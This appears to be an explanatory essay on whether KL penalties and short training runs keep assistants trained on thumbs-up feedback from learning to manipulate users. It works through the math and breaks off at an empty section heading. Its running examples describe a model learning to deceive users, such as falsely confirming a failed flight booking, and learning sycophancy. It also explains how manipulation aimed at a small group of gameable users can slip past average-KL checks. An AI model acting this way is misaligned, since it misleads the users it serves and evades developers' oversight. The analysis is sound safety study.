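# KL penalties and short training runs as a limit on learned user influence

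## Background: training on user feedback, the KL penalty and Goodhart's law

Developers build chat assistants such as ChatGPT in stages. They first train a language model to predict the next word in a very large body of text (pretraining), then train it on example answers that people wrote, and then apply reinforcement learning. In this last stage, the model produces answers, each answer receives a numerical reward, and training makes answers with high rewards more probable. In the common version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), paid raters compare pairs of answers, and a second model, the reward model, learns to predict which answer the raters will prefer. Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues (2020), in *Learning to summarize from human feedback*, used this method to produce summaries of Reddit posts that their raters preferred to the posters' own summaries.

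Developers can also base the reward on feedback from the product's users, such as thumbs-up and thumbs-down clicks. *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (Williams, Carroll et al., 2024) points out that this feedback is free to developers and that training on user satisfaction suits their commercial interest. But the assistant may learn to earn good ratings by influencing its users instead of helping them. Two ordinary features of training might keep this tendency mild. Developers penalize the model for moving far from where it started, and they stop training fairly soon.

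### Why a rating from the user rewards influence

Unlike paid raters, who usually read other people's conversations, users rate replies that were written to them. Any reply that changes what a user believes, feels or decides can therefore change the rating too, whether or not it benefits the user.

Suppose a user asks an assistant to book a Friday flight to New York. The assistant calls a booking tool, which returns an error that the user cannot see. If the assistant reports the error, the user is annoyed and clicks thumbs down. If it says the seat is booked, the user clicks thumbs up and discovers at the airport that there is no booking. The assistant might instead question whether New York is a good idea in this weather. The user then drops the trip and leaves a friendly rating without ever hearing about the error. Training uses only the ratings, so it makes the false confirmation and the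 remark about the weather more likely and the honest report less likely. Williams and colleagues built a training environment on this pattern, with a second language model playing the user, and their assistants learned both behaviors.

Both replies are influence strategies, meaning they raise the user's feedback by changing or exploiting the user's beliefs, mood or judgement without serving the user better. Williams and colleagues call a user gameable if harmful means can get that user to give positive feedback. In the booking case every user is gameable, because nobody sees the tool call. In other cases it depends on the user. Someone who badly wants permission to start drinking again may reward an assistant for granting it, while another user with the same problem would rather hear the difficult truth.

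*AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (Carroll, Foote et al., 2024) formalizes the incentive. In its model, a person's cognitive state θ covers preferences, beliefs and emotions. The AI system's actions can change θ, and the person judges each action from his current state. In one example, Bob at first wants to see no conspiracy theories. Showing him one loses the system 100 points of reward but turns him into a conspiracy theorist, and each further one then earns 100 points. Over any horizon longer than two steps, the policy that maximizes total reward therefore keeps influencing him, even though Bob reports his satisfaction accurately every time. A system that judged everything by Bob's initial state would instead hold him to the views he started with, even if those included conspiracy theories. In the booking case, one reply is enough for the incentive to arise.

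These arguments establish an incentive, but its effect on an assistant's behaviour depends on how far training moves the model. The standard measure of that distance is KL divergence.

### Policies, rewards and the KL penalty

A policy is the model seen as a probability distribution over responses to the conversation so far. The reference policy is the pretrained or supervised model that reinforcement learning starts from. Training maximizes a proxy reward, such as a reward model's score or a user's click. The gold reward is the quantity that the proxy stands for, here how well the reply served the user. Experimenters can't measure the gold reward directly, so they often use a larger reward model in its place.

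The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence measures the movement from the reference policy π_ref to the trained policy π. Draw a response y to the conversation x from the trained policy, take the natural logarithm of the ratio between its probability under the trained policy and its probability under the reference policy, and average over many draws:

$$D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref}) = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}\left[\log \frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{ref}(y|x)}\right]$$

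KL divergence is measured here in nats. In the failed booking example, all replies are either honest reports or false confirmations. Suppose the reference policy produces an honest report 90% of the time and a false confirmation 10% of the time, and training has brought the split to 50/50. The divergence is then 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.1) + 0.5 × ln(0.5/0.9), or 0.80 − 0.29 = 0.51 nats. If training had made every reply a false confirmation, the divergence would be ln 10, about 2.3 nats. Actual replies also differ in wording, so the divergence over full texts is at least this large. The measure is not symmetric, and swapping the two policies in the 50/50 case gives 0.37 nats.

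Developers put this quantity into the training objective as a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi}[r(x,y)] \;-\; \beta_{KL}\, D_{KL}(\pi \,\|\, \pi_{ref})$$

The first term is the expected proxy reward, and the weight β_KL sets the penalty per nat of divergence. In practice the training code subtracts β_KL times the log-ratio from the reward of each response, and the average of those deductions is the KL term. Stiennon and colleagues included it to keep the policy varied, so that it does not collapse onto one stock answer, and to stop it from producing texts too unlike those used to train the reward model. The second reason matters most here, because a reward model is trustworthy, if at all, on the kind of text that its training data covered. In *Over-Optimization and RLHF's Bad Reputation*, Nathan Lambert, who teaches a course on RLHF, calls the penalty the main tool used in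 practice against too much optimization.

*Theoretical Guarantees on the Best-of-n Alignment Policy* (Beirami, Agarwal and colleagues, 2024) gives the exact solution to the penalized objective, in which each response has a probability proportional to π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x,y)/β_KL). The penalty therefore rules out no response that the reference policy could already produce. Instead, β_KL sets how much a higher reward increases a response's probability. If a false confirmation earns one unit of reward more than an honest report and β_KL is 0.46, the optimal policy multiplies the odds of a false confirmation by about 9, which raises its share from 10% to about 50%. With β_KL at half that value, the share would be about 90%.

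The exact solution describes where training would end if it ran to completion, but most runs stop earlier. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measure optimization distance as d, the square root of the KL divergence. In their runs without a penalty, KL grew roughly with the square of the number of training steps, so d grew roughly in proportion to the number of steps. They also found that a penalty affected the gold reward much as stopping early did, though they warn that this result may be sensitive to their training settings. This is a fair reason to treat penalties and short runs as two ways to keep the optimization distance small, at least until evidence shows that their effects differ.

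### Best-of-n, the simplest form of optimization

One can optimize a proxy without any training by drawing n responses from the reference policy, scoring each with the reward model and keeping the one with the highest score. OpenAI's post *Measuring Goodhart's law* describes this as perhaps the simplest way to optimize a proxy. For WebGPT, a question-answering model that could browse the web, the best of 64 answers beat the version that OpenAI had trained by reinforcement learning.

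Best-of-n sampling illustrates how much a policy can gain from a small KL divergence. The usual formula for its divergence from the reference policy is log n − (n−1)/n, which gives 0.64 nats for n = 4, about 3.2 for n = 64, 5.9 for n = 1,000 and 10 for n = 60,000. A single new draw from the reference policy outscores the best of four others only one time in five, so the best-of-4 policy wins up to 80% of comparisons, as judged by the reward model, at a divergence of less than two thirds of a nat. After that, each additional nat requires nearly three times as many samples as the one before.

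Beirami and colleagues proved that the formula is an upper bound and can far exceed the true divergence. With only two equally probable responses, one better than the other, the true divergence never exceeds ln 2 (0.69 nats) however large n becomes, while the formula grows without limit. The formula is nearly exact when every individual response is improbable, as with long texts. It can be far too high for coarse choices between a few kinds of reply, and a good deal of user influence consists of such choices.

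### Four ways in which a rating can mislead

Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, is commonly stated as "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." For reward models, the usual term is overoptimization, the stage at which the proxy reward still rises while the gold reward falls. Unlike an overfitted model, which does badly on new examples of its task, an overoptimized model has become better at earning proxy reward on new conversations as well as old ones.

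*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four variants of the law. It describes a regulator who uses a metric because they can't observe the goal directly. In training on user feedback, the regulator is the developer and the metric is the user's rating.

Regressional Goodhart is the mildest form of Goodhart's law. Suppose the developer reinforces the best-rated tenth of all replies. Some were rated highly because they helped, and others because the question was easy or the user was in a good mood. Selecting by rating selects for luck as well as quality, so quality improves by less than the measured gain. If quality and luck both follow normal distributions with equal variance, half of the measured gain is real. Manheim and Garrabrant regard this effect as unavoidable, since no metric is exact.

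In extremal Goodhart, optimization pushes the policy to outputs where the rating no longer tracks the goal. For example, users tend to rate fuller answers above curt ones, and at the lengths the reference policy normally produces, the fuller answer usually is better. But a policy that keeps lengthening its answers will eventually write very long ones, which users skim and rate on how thorough they look. Gao and colleagues also use answer length as their example, and report seeing optimized policies write very long answers where a short one would have been better.

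Causal Goodhart occurs when training raises the rating through a feature that accompanies quality but does not produce it. For example, a model that has learned the relevant facts tends to answer both correctly and confidently, and users reward the confidence. Training can then increase confidence without improving accuracy, so a confident tone is no longer a reliable sign of a correct answer.

Adversarial Goodhart requires a second party that acts on the metric. Manheim and Garrabrant illustrate one form with the story, possibly a legend, of colonial officials in India who paid a bounty for dead cobras, which led people to breed them. The bounty itself gave people a goal opposed to the officials' own, and they raised the metric by changing something the officials had treated as fixed. Learned user influence closely resembles this. The developer rewards good ratings and treats the user's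 beliefs as fixed, and the policy raises its ratings by changing those beliefs, as the false booking confirmation does. The policy does not need to intend this, because reinforcing whatever earned a thumbs-up is enough. Manheim and Garrabrant also class the cobra effect as causal, and it can occur without extreme values of the metric, so moderate training may not be enough to prevent it.

### The hypothesis as two claims

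The hope that KL penalties and short runs keep learned influence mild combines two claims:

- (a) Penalties and short runs keep the optimization distance small.
- (b) At small distances only regressional effects appear, so users get less than the ratings suggest but are not worse off.

Claim (a) concerns what developers do, and it can be false while (b) is true, because developers may not use the protection available to them. A developer might set β_KL low, or train in rounds and measure the KL penalty from the previous round's model, so that small changes add up to a large one.

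*Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they act in, gives the intuition behind claim (b). Typical outputs avoid extremal Goodhart, and optimizing too hard takes a system out of the typical range. That is plausible for extremely long answers. It is less obviously right for a false booking confirmation, because the same assistant writes that short, ordinary sentence truthfully whenever the tool works. Gao and colleagues note that a very small but well-aimed change to a policy could alter its behaviour substantially within a small KL budget, a fixed upper limit on the divergence. If influence strategies lie close to the reference policy, training can be as cautious as claim (a) requires and still teach them.

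The evidence bears on the two claims unevenly. Mathematical results can establish the conditions under which (b) is true. For example, *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) derives only a weak Goodhart effect when the gap between measure and goal is normally distributed, and a strong one for some distributions with heavier tails. Finding out which distribution fits real users requires measurement. Scaling-law experiments can measure the distance at which the gold reward peaks, but their proxy is a fixed network with no beliefs for the policy to change. Gao and colleagues did not expect adversarial effects in their results, because their models were too weak for such strategies, and they advise caution in extrapolating.

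Experiments with simulated users supply the missing user reactions, but the experimenter decides how gullible the users are. For example, *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL* (2026) instructs one kind of simulated user to dislike sycophantic replies, and an experimenter could as easily have instructed it to like them. Such experiments can show that training finds influence strategies when some users are susceptible, and roughly how soon, but not how many real users are susceptible.

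In studies with human raters, the susceptibility is real rather than assumed. Stiennon and colleagues found that labellers' preference for the summaries rose under light optimization and then fell as the KL penalty loosened. But these raters were judging summaries of other people's posts and had no stake in the content, whereas users of deployed systems have real stakes. The best-known case from deployment is the GPT-4o update of 25 April 2025. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update made ChatGPT noticeably more sycophantic, and the company began to withdraw it three days later. Outsiders can seldom tell how far the policy had moved in such cases, so a failure in production does not show which of the two claims was wrong.

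## What a KL penalty charges for a rare behaviour

Whether cautious training can keep influence strategies rare depends partly on how much KL divergence those strategies require. The minimum can be calculated exactly from how often the reference policy and the trained policy each show the behaviour. It is fairly large for a behaviour that must appear in every conversation and small for one that only a few users ever encounter.

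### How the penalty reweights responses

Written out with the factor Z that makes the probabilities sum to one, the optimum of the penalized objective given earlier is

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{\pi_{ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta_{KL}}}{Z(x)}, \qquad Z(x) = \sum_y \pi_{ref}(y|x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta_{KL}}$$

Statisticians call this reweighting exponential tilting. *Power Distribution Bridges Sampling, Self-Reward RL, and Self-Distillation* (2026) proves the result in a few lines. Take the logarithm of the first formula and solve it for the reward, which gives r = β_KL ln(π*/π_ref) + β_KL ln Z. Now put this expression into the objective for an arbitrary policy π. The reference probabilities cancel, and what remains is

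$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[r] - \beta_{KL} D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{ref}) = \beta_{KL}\ln Z(x) - \beta_{KL} D_{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$$

The first term on the right is the same for every policy. The second is never positive, because KL divergence is never negative, and it is zero only when π equals π*. So π* is the unique optimum. Dymetman (2026), in *Exponential families from a single KL identity*, traces the formula to work on control theory by Todorov and Kappen in the 2000s, and says that language model researchers largely rediscovered it.

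The formula describes the policy that training pulls towards, but Fan (2026), in *Unifying ICL, SFT, KL-Regularized RL Through a Bayesian Lens*, cautions that practical algorithms optimize approximations of the objective and may not reach it. The multiplier depends only on the reward, so a reply that earned its thumbs-up by misleading the user has its probability multiplied by the same factor as an equally rated reply that helped. *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) calls the KL term a "last-resort hedge" because it limits how far the policy can follow a bad proxy but does not correct the proxy.

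Tilting has a simple effect on a whole class of responses. Let p be the base rate of some behaviour, the probability that the reference policy shows it, and let q be its probability after training. If every response with the behaviour earns Δ more reward than every response without it, then

$$\frac{q}{1-q} = \frac{p}{1-p}\,e^{\Delta/\beta_{KL}}$$

Suppose the reference policy falsely confirms a failed booking one time in a thousand. The odds are 1 to 999, so a false confirmation becomes as likely as an honest report when exp(Δ/β_KL) reaches 999, which requires a reward advantage of 6.91 β_KL. In the earlier booking example, where the base rate was 10%, the required advantage was 2.20 β_KL, so making the behaviour a hundred times rarer only about triples it.

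Because real rewards vary within each class, the multiplier on the odds is the average of exp(r/β_KL) among the reference policy's responses with the behaviour, divided by the same average among its other responses. The exponential gives high rewards disproportionate weight, so a few very highly rated manipulative replies can raise the share of the whole class. The next section depends on how high those rewards can be.

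### The optimum as a Bayesian update

Korbak, Perez and Buckley (2022), in *RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference*, interpret the same formula as a Bayesian update. The reference policy is the prior, the factor exp(r/β_KL) is the evidence, and the tilted policy is the posterior. In their example, the reward is the logarithm of the probability that a text is inoffensive. With β_KL = 1, the optimal policy is then the reference policy conditioned on the text being inoffensive. This is equivalent to filtering out the reference policy's offensive texts and keeping the rest in the same relative proportions.

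The same reading applies to thumbs-up clicks. Suppose the reward is the log probability that the user clicks thumbs up, and users approve 90% of false confirmations and 10% of honest error reports. With β_KL = 1, the optimal policy is the reference policy conditioned on one thumbs-up. This multiplies the odds of a false confirmation by 9 and raises the share of false confirmations from 0.1% to 0.9% of replies. Setting β_KL to one quarter is equivalent to conditioning on approval from four independent users. The odds are then multiplied by 9⁴ = 6,561, and false confirmations make up 87% of replies.

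So β_KL determines how much evidence each rating supplies, but that evidence is only of the user's approval. In the booking case, users approve because they do not know what happened. A true Bayesian who wanted to know which replies served the user would give less weight to a thumbs-up from someone who could not see the tool call, but the training objective makes no such adjustment.

Korbak and colleagues developed this view to explain why developers need the penalty. Without it, the optimal policy puts all its probability on the highest-scoring response, or on those tied for first place, even if the reward captures human preferences perfectly. They call this distribution collapse. In an unpenalized run carried to completion, a manipulative reply would therefore take over if it scored even slightly higher than an honest one. With the penalty, a reward advantage much smaller than β_KL has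 little effect on the policy. Korbak and colleagues concede that their account gives limited guidance on how to set hyperparameters such as β_KL, the number a developer worried about influence would most like to know.

### The least cost of making a behaviour common

Rewards are hard to compare across training runs because each reward model has its own scale. KL divergence, measured in nats, is easier to compare, and one can ask what minimum divergence any method needs to raise a behaviour's probability from p to q.

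Sort all possible responses into those that show the behaviour, A, and those that do not, B. The KL divergence then splits exactly into three parts:

$$D_{KL}(\pi\|\pi_{ref}) = \left[q\ln\frac{q}{p} + (1-q)\ln\frac{1-q}{1-p}\right] + q\,D_A + (1-q)\,D_B$$

Here D_A is the divergence between the two policies over responses in A alone, and D_B is the same for B. Neither can be negative, so the bracket is the smallest KL divergence that can move the behaviour's probability from p to q. A policy reaches this minimum if it scales up the probabilities of all responses in A by one factor and scales down those of all responses in B by another. A uniform reward advantage does this. Dymetman proves more generally that, among all distributions with a given average of some feature, the tilted one has the smallest KL divergence from the reference.

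The table below gives the KL penalty for raising a behaviour from a base rate of one in a thousand to each higher rate. The last column gives the uniform reward advantage at which the penalized optimum shows the behaviour at that rate.

| Share of replies with the behaviour, q | Least KL cost (nats) | Reward advantage needed (in units of β_KL) |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.014 | 2.31 |
| 10% | 0.37 | 4.71 |
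| 50% | 2.76 | 6.91 |
| 90% | 5.89 | 9.10 |
| 100% | 6.91 | no finite advantage suffices |

The break-even advantage, ln 999, and the KL penalty for making the behaviour certain, ln 1,000, are different quantities that both round to 6.91.

In the top row, the behaviour rises from 0.1% to 1% of replies for a KL divergence of only about one seventieth of a nat. The log-ratio is large on replies that show the behaviour, but these are only 1% of the trained policy's outputs, so they add little to the average. The increase in the behaviour could still matter a good deal for a product with millions of users.

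*Behavioural feasible set* (Park, 2026) uses the bracketed formula for the opposite worry, that a company may have too little room to change the recommendations of an assistant its vendor has already trained. If the assistant prefers one option 99% of the time, making it indifferent between that option and the alternative takes at least 1.61 nats. This looks like rigidity to Park, but it is a safeguard if the favoured option is honesty.

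The KL penalty also depends on which model is the reference. One of Park's scenarios asks whether a company should tell customers about a mistake that few of them will notice. Meta's Llama chose disclosure in 50% of runs before alignment training and in 96% afterwards. A policy could keep quiet half the time with zero KL divergence from the earlier model, but doing so would take 0.94 nats if the later model were the reference. These rates come from one-letter answers to a constructed question. Base rates for influence in conversation are harder to estimate, as a later section discusses.

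### What a KL budget guarantees

Developers can maximize reward within a KL budget K instead of using a penalty. In any one context, the two methods are nearly equivalent. *What Is Lost in Post-Training?* (2026) proves, for a closely related constraint, that every budget tight enough to change the optimum has a penalty weight that gives the same optimum, though that weight generally depends on the prompt and the reward. The advantage of a budget is that it gives a guarantee that holds for any reward.

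The guarantee follows from the cost formula. Gerchinovitz, Ménard and Stoltz (2017), in *Fano's inequality for random variables*, derive it as a step towards a classical result about how well anyone can tell hypotheses apart from data. Expand the bracket and collect the terms that contain only q, which are q ln q + (1−q) ln(1−q). Their sum is never below −ln 2, the value at q = 0.5. The term (1−q) ln(1/(1−p)) is never negative and can be dropped. So the cost is at least q ln(1/p) − ln 2, and since the cost cannot exceed the budget,

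$$q \le \frac{K + \ln 2}{\ln(1/p)}$$

For a behaviour with a base rate of one in a million and a KL budget of 1 nat, the bound is 1.69/13.8, or about 12%. The exact formula gives a ceiling of 9.5%. So within that budget, no reward signal, however badly chosen, can make the behaviour appear in more than about a tenth of replies in that context.

This protection is real but weak. If the base rate is low and the budget small, it rules out a policy that manipulates most of the time, but it still allows an increase from one in a million to nearly one in ten. Lowering the base rate helps slowly because the bound depends on it only through its logarithm. With p = 0.001, the same budget caps the behaviour at 25% (22% by the exact formula), so lowering the base rate a thousandfold, to one in a million, only halves the cap. Keeping a behaviour below 1% under a budget of 1 nat would require a base rate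 of about 10⁻⁴⁶ or less.

A KL penalty limits rare behaviours weakly because it averages over outputs, so two policies with the same KL divergence can show a rare behaviour at very different rates. Best-of-n sampling can never make a response more than n times as likely as it was. For n = 64, its KL divergence is at most about 3.2 nats, and a behaviour with a base rate of 0.1% can appear in at most 6.2% of replies, which is the chance that any of the 64 draws shows it. A policy trained by reinforcement learning could show that behaviour in 56% of replies with the same KL divergence.

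In *Robust bounds on risk-sensitive functionals via Rényi divergence*, Atar, Chowdhary and Dupuis (2013) point out that the standard KL-based bounds are of little use for rare events. They instead use Rényi divergence, a family of measures that can give large probability ratios more weight than KL does. For one member of the family, their inequality becomes q ≤ √p × exp(R), where R is the divergence in their normalization. A limit of R = 1 would cap the probability of the one-in-a-million behaviour at 0.27%. The penalty described so far uses KL, so it provides only the looser guarantee.

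### Behaviours that the reference policy never shows

If p is zero, the KL penalty for any q above zero is infinite, because the ratio q/p is infinite. Tilting also leaves q at zero, since zero times any multiplier is zero. A finite KL budget or a positive β_KL therefore keeps such a behaviour impossible, whatever reward it would earn.

Cohen, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *RL, But Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do*, regard this as a reason to prefer KL divergence to other measures of distance. A limit on total variation distance, for instance, restricts how much the two policies can differ in the probability they give any event, so a limit of 0.01 could let a previously impossible behaviour rise to 1% of replies. They also prove that under such a limit the only actions that gain probability are those that maximize the reward, which is a problem if the reward is flawed.

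For a language model the protection is mostly theoretical, because the model computes the next word by turning scores into probabilities, and this step gives every word in its vocabulary at least a tiny probability. Every text therefore has a base rate above zero. A model trained to imitate people should also, in principle, keep some probability on things those people would never do. Cohen and colleagues argue that a careful imitator in a new situation has not seen enough to rule such actions out.

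A small KL divergence from the reference policy need not mean a small divergence from the people that policy imitates. Suppose a firm's human agents never confirm a booking that failed, while the reference model trained on their transcripts does so once in a million times. A trained policy that matches the model exactly has zero divergence from the model and infinite divergence from the agents. The penalty measures only divergence from the model, so it can permit behaviours that the agents never show but the model occasionally does. Making a one-in-a-billion behaviour certain takes a divergence of 20.7 nats, which is large but finite.

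The penalty also does not rule out bad outputs that the reference policy already produces. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) notes that any policy that produces them less often than the optimal policy does will score lower on the objective.

Short runs add a protection that the KL formula does not account for, because training can only reinforce replies it has sampled. A run that samples 100,000 replies to failed bookings has about a 10% chance of containing a one-in-a-million false confirmation, but it would contain about a hundred examples of a behaviour with a base rate of one in a thousand. Training can still reach the rarer behaviour in steps, since reinforcing common, vague reassurances ("your trip is in good hands") may make outright false confirmations more likely before any have earned a reward.

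### Averages over users

The penalties so far apply to one context. Training averages KL over all the conversations in a batch, so a large KL in a few of them can have little effect on the average.

Suppose that 2% of users are gameable and that the assistant can recognize them from what they write. Training raises a harmful behaviour from 0.1% to 100% of replies to these users and leaves replies to everyone else unchanged. The KL divergence is then 6.91 nats for each conversation with a gameable user and zero for every other conversation, so the average over users is 0.02 × 6.91, or 0.14 nats. Recognizing the user adds no divergence, because KL divergence compares the policies before and after training given the same conversation so far, which already includes the signs that identify the user. Williams and colleagues tested a case of this kind, with 2% of their simulated users gameable.

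An average of 0.14 nats could also come from a policy that shows the behaviour to all users alike, in 4.8% of replies, so the average alone is not enough to tell the two policies apart. The guarantee has the same limitation. Gerchinovitz and colleagues prove that when K is an average over contexts, the bound holds for the average frequency of the behaviour. With K = 0.14, the bound limits that frequency to 12%. A policy that manipulates every gameable user and nobody else has an average frequency of about 2%, far below the limit.

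A penalty with a fixed weight handles this case better than an average budget does. The penalized objective splits into a separate problem for each prompt, as the proof in *Power Distribution* makes explicit. At the optimum, the behaviour therefore needs an advantage of 6.91 β_KL to reach half of the replies to gameable users, whether they are 2% of all users or all of them. But developers often adjust the weight during training to hold the KL divergence near a target, as *Catastrophic Goodhart* (2024) notes. Such a rule responds to the average, and complete manipulation of the 2% minority adds only 0.14 nats to it. If the average is below the target, the rule lowers β_KL for all users, including the gameable ones.

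A worst-case limit would prevent the behaviour from being concentrated on a small group of users. Park gives every context its own budget, and Cohen and colleagues define their constraint as a maximum over everything the agent might observe, including anything a user might write. Under a limit of 0.14 nats in each conversation, gameable users would see the behaviour in at most 4.8% of replies, like everybody else. But Park observes that flexibility and safety draw on the same budget. Switching from a wrong answer to a right one on some kind of question may take several nats, so a limit tight enough to protect a vulnerable minority would hold back learning wherever the reference policy is usually wrong.

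### Tokens, replies and conversations

Language models write in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and training code computes the penalty token by token. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the usual arrangement, in which each token incurs β_KL times the difference between its log-probabilities under the two policies, while the reward arrives once at the end of the reply. The chain rule for KL divergence connects the small charges with the total:

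$$D_{KL}(\text{whole conversation}) = \sum_t \mathbb{E}_{h_t \sim \pi}\left[D_{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|h_t)\,\|\,\pi_{ref}(\cdot|h_t)\big)\right]$$

Here h_t is the conversation up to the model's t-th token, and the average is over conversations that the trained policy produces. The user's messages add nothing to the penalty because, given the same history, the user's reply has the same probability whichever policy the model used, and that probability cancels out of the ratio. So if a reply changes what the user believes, and the user then writes different things and rates more generously, the penalty doesn't count those changes.

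The per-token penalties over a reply add up to the divergence of the whole reply, so the usual penalty measures the total correctly. Developers can miss a large change if they report or limit the average per token, because the average shrinks as the text gets longer. Turning a one-in-a-thousand behaviour into a certainty takes 6.91 nats, which averages 0.035 nats per token over a reply of 200 tokens and 0.0035 over a conversation of ten such replies. A limit of 0.035 nats per token would allow about 7 nats in one reply and 70 in the conversation. Cohen and colleagues therefore advise developers to think in terms of total KL divergence instead of KL per token.

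The average also doesn't show which tokens the divergence falls on. The first few words of a reply about the failed booking, such as "You're all set" or "Unfortunately", may determine the rest of it. After the false opening, the reference policy would itself go on to give a seat number and wish the user a pleasant flight. Nearly all of the 6.91 nats then come from a few tokens, and the remaining 190 or so tokens add almost nothing.

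The same holds across turns. The chain rule compares the policies given the history, which after the first reply contains the first falsehood. If the reference policy would keep up the story half the time at each later turn, nine further turns add 9 × 0.69 nats to the first reply's 6.91, for a total of 13.1. If it would nearly always keep up the story, the total stays close to 6.91 nats however long the conversation lasts. By comparison, ten replies that each needed a fresh one-in-a-thousand departure would total 69 nats. Cohen and colleagues found a largely one-off KL increase of this kind in an experiment.

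Ratings, however, can recur. When training maximizes the total reward of a conversation and the user rates all ten replies, an advantage of 0.69 β_KL per reply adds up to the 6.91 β_KL needed to make the behaviour as likely as not. In long conversations, a small gain in each rating can therefore outweigh the KL penalty on an influence strategy, as long as the strategy needs only one unlikely step.

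## How the tails of the reward error decide whether a KL penalty protects

Whether training helps or harms users depends on the reward error, the difference between the proxy reward and the gold reward. If the error is like ordinary noise, more optimization still helps, but less than the ratings suggest. If the error is occasionally enormous, a policy can get almost unlimited proxy reward with almost no KL divergence.

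### Errors that behave like ordinary noise

Let the proxy reward be U = X + Z, where X is the gold reward and Z is the error. Gao and colleagues give an identity for the mild case. If X and Z are independent and normally distributed, then replies with proxy reward u have an average gold reward of

$$\mathbb{E}[X \mid U=u] = \mathbb{E}[X] + \big(u - \mathbb{E}[X] - \mathbb{E}[Z]\big)\,\frac{\mathrm{Var}(X)}{\mathrm{Var}(X)+\mathrm{Var}(Z)}$$

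The gold gain is the proxy gain times a fixed fraction. If quality has variance 1 and the error has variance 3, replies that score 4 points above average on the proxy are 1 point better in quality on average, and the other 3 points are error. With an error variance of 0.25, 3.2 of the 4 points would be quality.

A ratio of variances is positive, so under these assumptions every extra point of proxy reward adds some gold reward. For normally distributed rewards, exponential tilting raises the average proxy reward by √(2·KL) standard deviations. In the example the proxy's standard deviation is 2, so a KL of 2 nats adds 4 points of proxy reward and 1 point of gold reward, and 8 nats adds twice as much of each. Claim (b) holds here in a stronger form, because the only effects at any KL distance are regressional.

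The identity also holds, up to a small remainder, when the error is not normally distributed but stays within a narrow band around its mean. In both cases the gold reward must be normal and the error independent of it. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the gold reward rose and then fell, and they infer that either the error broke these assumptions or another kind of Goodhart effect was present.

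For user feedback, independence is the doubtful assumption. If everything stays normal but the error correlates with quality, the fraction becomes (Var(X) + Cov(X,Z)) / Var(U). Suppose quality has a standard deviation of 1, the error has a standard deviation of 2, and their correlation is −0.6, so users tend to overrate worse replies. The fraction is then −0.08, and each point of proxy reward gained lowers gold reward by 0.08 points from the start of training. Failed bookings have this structure because the user overrates the reply that harms him. In such conversations a KL penalty slows the damage, but optimization doesn't help even at the start.

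### Errors with heavy tails

*Catastrophic Goodhart*, by Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, replaces the normally distributed error with more general distributions. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability P(Z > t) that a draw Z exceeds t shrinks more slowly than any exponential, so that e^{at} × P(Z > t) goes to infinity for every a > 0. Power laws and lognormal distributions are heavy-tailed, while normal and exponential distributions are light-tailed.

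Its central theorem concerns a reference policy whose reward is heavy-tailed with a finite mean. For any target M and any ε, however small, some policy has an average reward above M and a KL divergence from the reference policy below ε. The proof constructs one:

1. Pick a high threshold t.
2. Raise the probability of a reward above t to c/t, and scale down the probability of everything else to compensate.
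3. The average reward then rises by about c or more, because each of those rewards is larger than t.
4. The KL divergence is at most about (c/t) × ln(1/P(Z > t)). With a heavy tail this logarithm grows more slowly than t, so the divergence goes to zero as t increases, while the gain stays at c or above.

Suppose the reward is at least 1 and exceeds t with probability 1/t³, which gives a mean of 1.5. Rewards above 1,000 then have probability one in a billion. Raising that probability to 1% adds 15 points to the average reward and requires a KL divergence of 0.15 nats. Rewards above a million have probability 10⁻¹⁸, and raising that to one in 100,000 adds the same 15 points with only 0.0003 nats. If the reward instead followed an exponential distribution with mean 1, a gain of 15 points would take at least 12.2 nats, and with a standard normal reward it would take at least 112.5.

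A stronger penalty doesn't help, because for every β_KL some policy's reward exceeds its penalty. The penalized objective therefore has no maximum, and the tilting formula doesn't apply because its normalizing factor is infinite.

By a companion theorem, if the gold reward itself is light-tailed, its gain over the reference policy goes to zero as the KL divergence goes to zero. The proxy reward can therefore grow without bound while users are served no better than by the reference policy. The title of *Catastrophic Goodhart* refers to this failure to improve, but the theorem does not imply that users end up worse off than before training.

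Light tails reverse the conclusion. If gold reward and error are independent and light-tailed, and gold reward has no upper limit, then the optimal policy's gold reward grows without limit as β_KL goes to zero, so a weaker penalty ultimately serves users better.

Independence is still essential. In a counterexample from *Catastrophic Goodhart*, quality is standard normal and the error averages zero at every level of quality, but it varies only among middling replies, those within one standard deviation of the mean. There its standard deviation is 2. The highest scores then go almost entirely to middling replies with lucky errors, so selecting ever harder on the proxy stops improving quality. (The paper gives the limiting quality as average. By my calculation it is one standard deviation above average, at the top edge of the middling band, but quality stalls either way.)

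The three also model optimization as keeping only replies whose proxy reward exceeds a threshold. If the error has a sufficiently heavier tail than the gold reward, the average gold reward of the surviving replies returns to its starting level as the threshold rises. This happens because when the sum of a heavy-tailed and a light-tailed quantity is very large, the heavy-tailed one is almost always the reason. *Take Goodhart Seriously* (2025) describes a gradual change, in which strong optimization first becomes useless and then harmful as the error's tail gets heavier relative to the goal's.

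These theorems prove that bad policies exist, but training may not find them. *Catastrophic Goodhart* considers it more likely that KL and reward would both grow under a fixed penalty, which might still improve the gold reward. It is more pessimistic about runs that hold KL near a target. There, the policy can raise its average reward by making its rare exploits more extreme, which need not use more KL. Once the average reward is large, the policy loses little reward if its other replies get worse again.

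### The tails of real reward models

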